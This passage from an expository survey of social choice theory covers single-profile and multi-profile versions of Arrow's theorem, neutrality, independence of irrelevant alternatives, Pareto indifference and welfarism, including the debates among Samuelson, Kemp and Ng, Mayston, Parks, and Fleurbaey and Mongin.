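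The comparison with majority voting is a better defence of neutrality in elections, where voters may want a procedure that ignores what the alternatives are. Even in voting, though, neutrality is not always attractive. Pollak noted that under neutrality, if a group of jurors can elect a foreman against the opposition of the rest, the same group can convict the defendant against that opposition. Most legal systems treat the two decisions differently for reasons unrelated to how many jurors hold each view.

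### Whether a one-profile dictator matters

Another reply to these theorems is that the dictator in their conclusion may be innocuous. Hylland observed that a dictator at a single profile may just be someone who agrees with the outcome of a democratic decision. Feldman and Serrano add that someone who is indifferent among all the alternatives counts as a dictator, as does each of three people with identical preferences on a committee of five that uses majority voting.

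The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the problem can also arise with several profiles. Zelig, who has no preferences of his own, is on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense on this restricted domain, even though he only follows others.

Feldman and Serrano reply that their diversity conditions exclude cases such as the committee with three like-minded members. On a sufficiently diverse profile, the dictator also wins when everyone else disagrees, as person 1 does when society ranks (30, 10, 10) above (20, 30, 30), and this would be hard to explain as the result of majority voting. But the ranking still does not show that person 1 has power, because it does not show what would happen if person 1's preferences changed. The ranking in the pie example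 is objectionable because it always favours the same person, whether or not that person has any influence over it.

### How IIA extends neutrality to other profiles

Strong neutrality extends single-profile neutrality to comparisons between profiles. If each person's preference between x and y at one profile matches their preference between z and w at another, society must rank x and y at the first profile as it ranks z and w at the second. This implies both IIA, which is the case where only the profile changes, and single-profile neutrality, which is the case where only the pair changes.

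On an unrestricted domain with at least three alternatives, IIA and single-profile neutrality together imply strong neutrality. Suppose that x, y, z and w are all different, and that preferences over x and y at profile P match preferences over z and w at profile P′. Let Q be a profile at which everyone ranks x and y as at P, and z and w as at P′.

1. By IIA, society ranks x and y the same way at P and Q.
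2. By single-profile neutrality, society ranks z and w at Q as it ranks x and y there.
3. By IIA, society ranks z and w the same way at Q and P′.

The same steps work if the pairs share one alternative. They fail if the second pair is the first in reverse order, because nobody can prefer x to y and y to x at the same profile Q. One can then use a third alternative, z, to go from x against y to x against z, then to y against z, and finally to y against x.

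This detour is unavailable when there are only two alternatives. Suppose a group declares a tie between a reform and the status quo if everyone is indifferent. Otherwise, it adopts the reform if at least two thirds of its members prefer it and keeps the status quo if not. This rule satisfies IIA and single-profile neutrality, but it violates strong neutrality because it favours the status quo.

Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the domain matters too, using an example like this one. Suppose the domain has only two profiles. At the first, person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, y, x. At the second, their rankings are exchanged. Society ranks x, y, z at both. IIA imposes no restriction because everyone's preference on every pair differs between the two profiles. Neutrality holds within each profile, since the social ranking matches person 1's throughout the first and person 2's throughout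 the second. But strong neutrality fails because the person whose ranking it matches changes between profiles.

Pareto indifference can replace single-profile neutrality in the derivation. At Q, everyone is now indifferent between x and z and between y and w, and has the same preferences over x and y as at P. By Pareto indifference, society is also indifferent between x and z and between y and w, so by transitivity it ranks x and y as it ranks z and w. As before, IIA implies that society ranks x and y the same way at P and Q, and z and w the same way at Q and P′. If the pairs overlap, the argument works by replacing one alternative at a time.

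This result is surprising because Pareto indifference seems much weaker than neutrality, and at a single profile it is. For example, suppose society ranks divisions of the chocolates by the smaller of the two shares. Pareto indifference holds because two people who each want more are never both indifferent between different divisions. But society sides with person 2 when it ranks (99, 1) above (100, 0) and with person 1 when it ranks (50, 50) above (49, 51), so it violates neutrality. On the full domain, IIA prevents society from treating some disagreements differently from others.

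IIA does not imply strong neutrality, even when combined with the Pareto condition. For example, a rule could adopt person 1's strict preferences and break person 1's ties in alphabetical order. This rule satisfies both conditions but violates strong neutrality, because it ranks x above y even when everyone is indifferent between them.

Sen concluded that anyone who objects to neutrality also has reason to question the conditions in Arrow's theorem that lead to it. Samuelson did not question those conditions for many years, and Fleurbaey and Mongin criticise him for attacking neutrality while praising IIA, as if the two were unrelated. He rejected IIA for welfare economics in 1987, but his example was about dividing apples between two people, and IIA has no content when there is only one good.

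### Whether neutrality follows from using rankings alone

After Samuelson's chocolate example, Kemp and Ng no longer defended neutrality as reasonable. They argued in 1977 that it only expresses the requirement that nothing but individual rankings should count. Mayston disagreed, and the two sides debated this profile:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, z, w, y |
| 2 | w, y, x, z |

Person 1 prefers x to y and z to w, and person 2 has the opposite preference on both pairs. Kemp and Ng thought that this gives society the same information about both pairs, so if it ties x and y, it should also tie z and w. But both people prefer w to y and x to z. If society follows these unanimous preferences and ties x and y, transitivity puts w above z.

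Mayston answered that the rankings do distinguish the two pairs. Person 1 places z and w between x and y, whereas person 2 places x and y between w and z. Maskin later treated such positions as evidence of how strong a preference is. The Borda count uses them, and so ranks x and y as person 1 does and z and w as person 2 does. Fleurbaey and Mongin think that Mayston was more faithful to what economists mean by ordinal information, because anyone can read these positions from the rankings without assigning utilities. Deciding to use only rankings therefore doesn't justify ignoring the positions, though there may be other reasons to ignore them.

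Parks instead derived neutrality from the formula E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)). He assumed that W stays the same when one changes the utility functions that represent people's preferences. This is a strong assumption, because the social ranking can then reverse even though nobody's preferences have changed. If two people's utilities are the numbers of chocolates they get, and W is the smaller of the two utilities, then (10, 10) has a value of 10 and ranks above (5, 20), which has a value of 5. Person 1's preferences stay the same if we measure person 1's utility by the square of the number of chocolates. But with the same W, (10, 10) now has the utilities 100 and 10 and a value of 10, while (5, 20) has the utilities 25 and 20 and a value of 20, so (5, 20) ranks higher.

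To avoid the reversal, one can change W so that it takes the square root of person 1's utility before comparing it with person 2's. Bergson and Samuelson both allowed W to change in this way. If W must stay fixed and the ranking must not depend on the choice of utility functions, the rule satisfies neutrality and, with the Pareto condition and enough diversity, has a dictator. Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore think Parks's argument rests on a mistake about what a Bergson–Samuelson function is. They find the same assumption in a 1980 article by Kevin Roberts.

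They also argue that Samuelson is partly to blame for the confusion. He sketched a suitable function in 1977 but did not explain that it depends only on preferences and still violates neutrality. Fleurbaey and Mongin complete the sketch with Pazner and Schmeidler's scoring rule. Most social choice theorists nevertheless accepted that a Bergson–Samuelson function must either compare utilities or be dictatorial. In Pearce's view, treating Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox led many economists to regard theoretical work on social welfare as a dead end.

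### Welfarism

A fixed W is a form of welfarism, the view that the goodness of a social state depends only on people's utilities in it. Formally, a rule is welfarist if there is a single ordering R* of lists of utilities such that, for every profile of utility functions U and all x and y,

x R y if and only if U(x) R* U(y),

where U(x) is the list (U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)). Rights, equality and people's motives can then affect the social ranking only through utilities. Because R* has to be the same for every profile, a rule can take the form W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)) at each profile without being welfarist.

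Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that a rule is welfarist if it has an unrestricted domain of utility functions and satisfies Pareto indifference and utility independence, a version of IIA for utilities. Utility independence requires the social ranking of x and y to be the same at two profiles if each person's utility from x and from y is the same at both profiles. The proof resembles the derivation of strong neutrality. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that Peter Hammond had reached a similar result in 1976 from utility independence and a weaker form of neutrality.

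Economists usually consider only some utility functions, such as those of people who always want more goods. Bordes and colleagues prove that the welfarism result still holds on a class of restricted domains suited to such cases. Their proof links overlapping triples of alternatives, as the proof of Arrow's theorem for economic preferences does.

A related theorem by Roberts replaces Pareto indifference with the Pareto condition and a continuity requirement. Under the theorem, there is a function W of utilities such that society prefers x to y whenever W is higher for x than for y. When W is equal for two alternatives, other considerations can decide between them. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, made a minor correction by replacing Roberts's continuity requirement with a different one.

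Utility independence applies in fewer cases than IIA because it requires utilities, not just preferences, to stay the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin use this difference to split IIA into two parts. Suppose the domain includes every set of utility functions that represents the same preferences as one in it. Then a rule satisfies IIA exactly when it satisfies utility independence and its ranking does not depend on which utility functions represent people's preferences. The table compares three rules for dividing goods.

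| | Sum of utilities | Pazner and Schmeidler's scores | Person 1 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on preferences | no | yes | yes |
| Satisfies utility independence | yes | no | yes |
| Satisfies Pareto indifference | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids a dictator | yes | yes | no |

A rule can avoid Arrow's theorem by comparing different people's utilities, which is the solution textbooks usually present. Adding up utilities does this, because the total depends on how large one person's gain is compared with another's loss. Another solution is to use preferences alone and give up utility independence. Pazner and Schmeidler's rule does this by considering which other bundles people find as good as their own. Fleurbaey and Mongin see no initial reason to prefer one solution to the other.

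### Translating results between the two settings

Pollak thought that nearly all results in social choice theory probably have single-profile analogues. In *The Single Profile Analogues to Multi Profile Theorems* (1984), Ariel Rubinstein used mathematical logic to study how single-profile and multi-profile theorems are related. Roberts also compared the two approaches in his 1980 article, and Fleurbaey and Mongin credit Roberts and d'Aspremont with strengthening the links between them.

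The single-profile theorem follows from Arrow's theorem by way of the function for a, b and c. For rules that satisfy Pareto indifference, Arrow's theorem also follows from the single-profile theorem. A two-person rule that satisfies IIA, the Pareto condition and Pareto indifference on the full domain also satisfies strong neutrality. Its domain includes the profile where person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, x, y. By the two-person proof, the social ranking at that profile agrees with the same person on every pair over which the two disagree. By strong neutrality, it also agrees with that person on every disagreement at every other profile.

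Suppose that society sides with person 1 whenever the two people have opposite preferences. The remaining case is a pair on which person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 is indifferent. By IIA, we can place a third alternative, z, between x and y in person 1's ranking and above both in person 2's without changing how society ranks x and y. Society then ranks x above z because it sides with person 1, and z above y by the Pareto condition. It therefore ranks x above y, so person 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

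Arrow's theorem can apply to three alternatives because it considers many preferences over them, while the theorems of Parks and of Kemp and Ng consider only one set of preferences and so need many alternatives. Feldman and Serrano conclude that fixing everyone's preferences does not remove the impossibility. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree about the mathematics but think the debate over the number of profiles distracted economists from asking whether neutrality and IIA are reasonable conditions for welfare economics.
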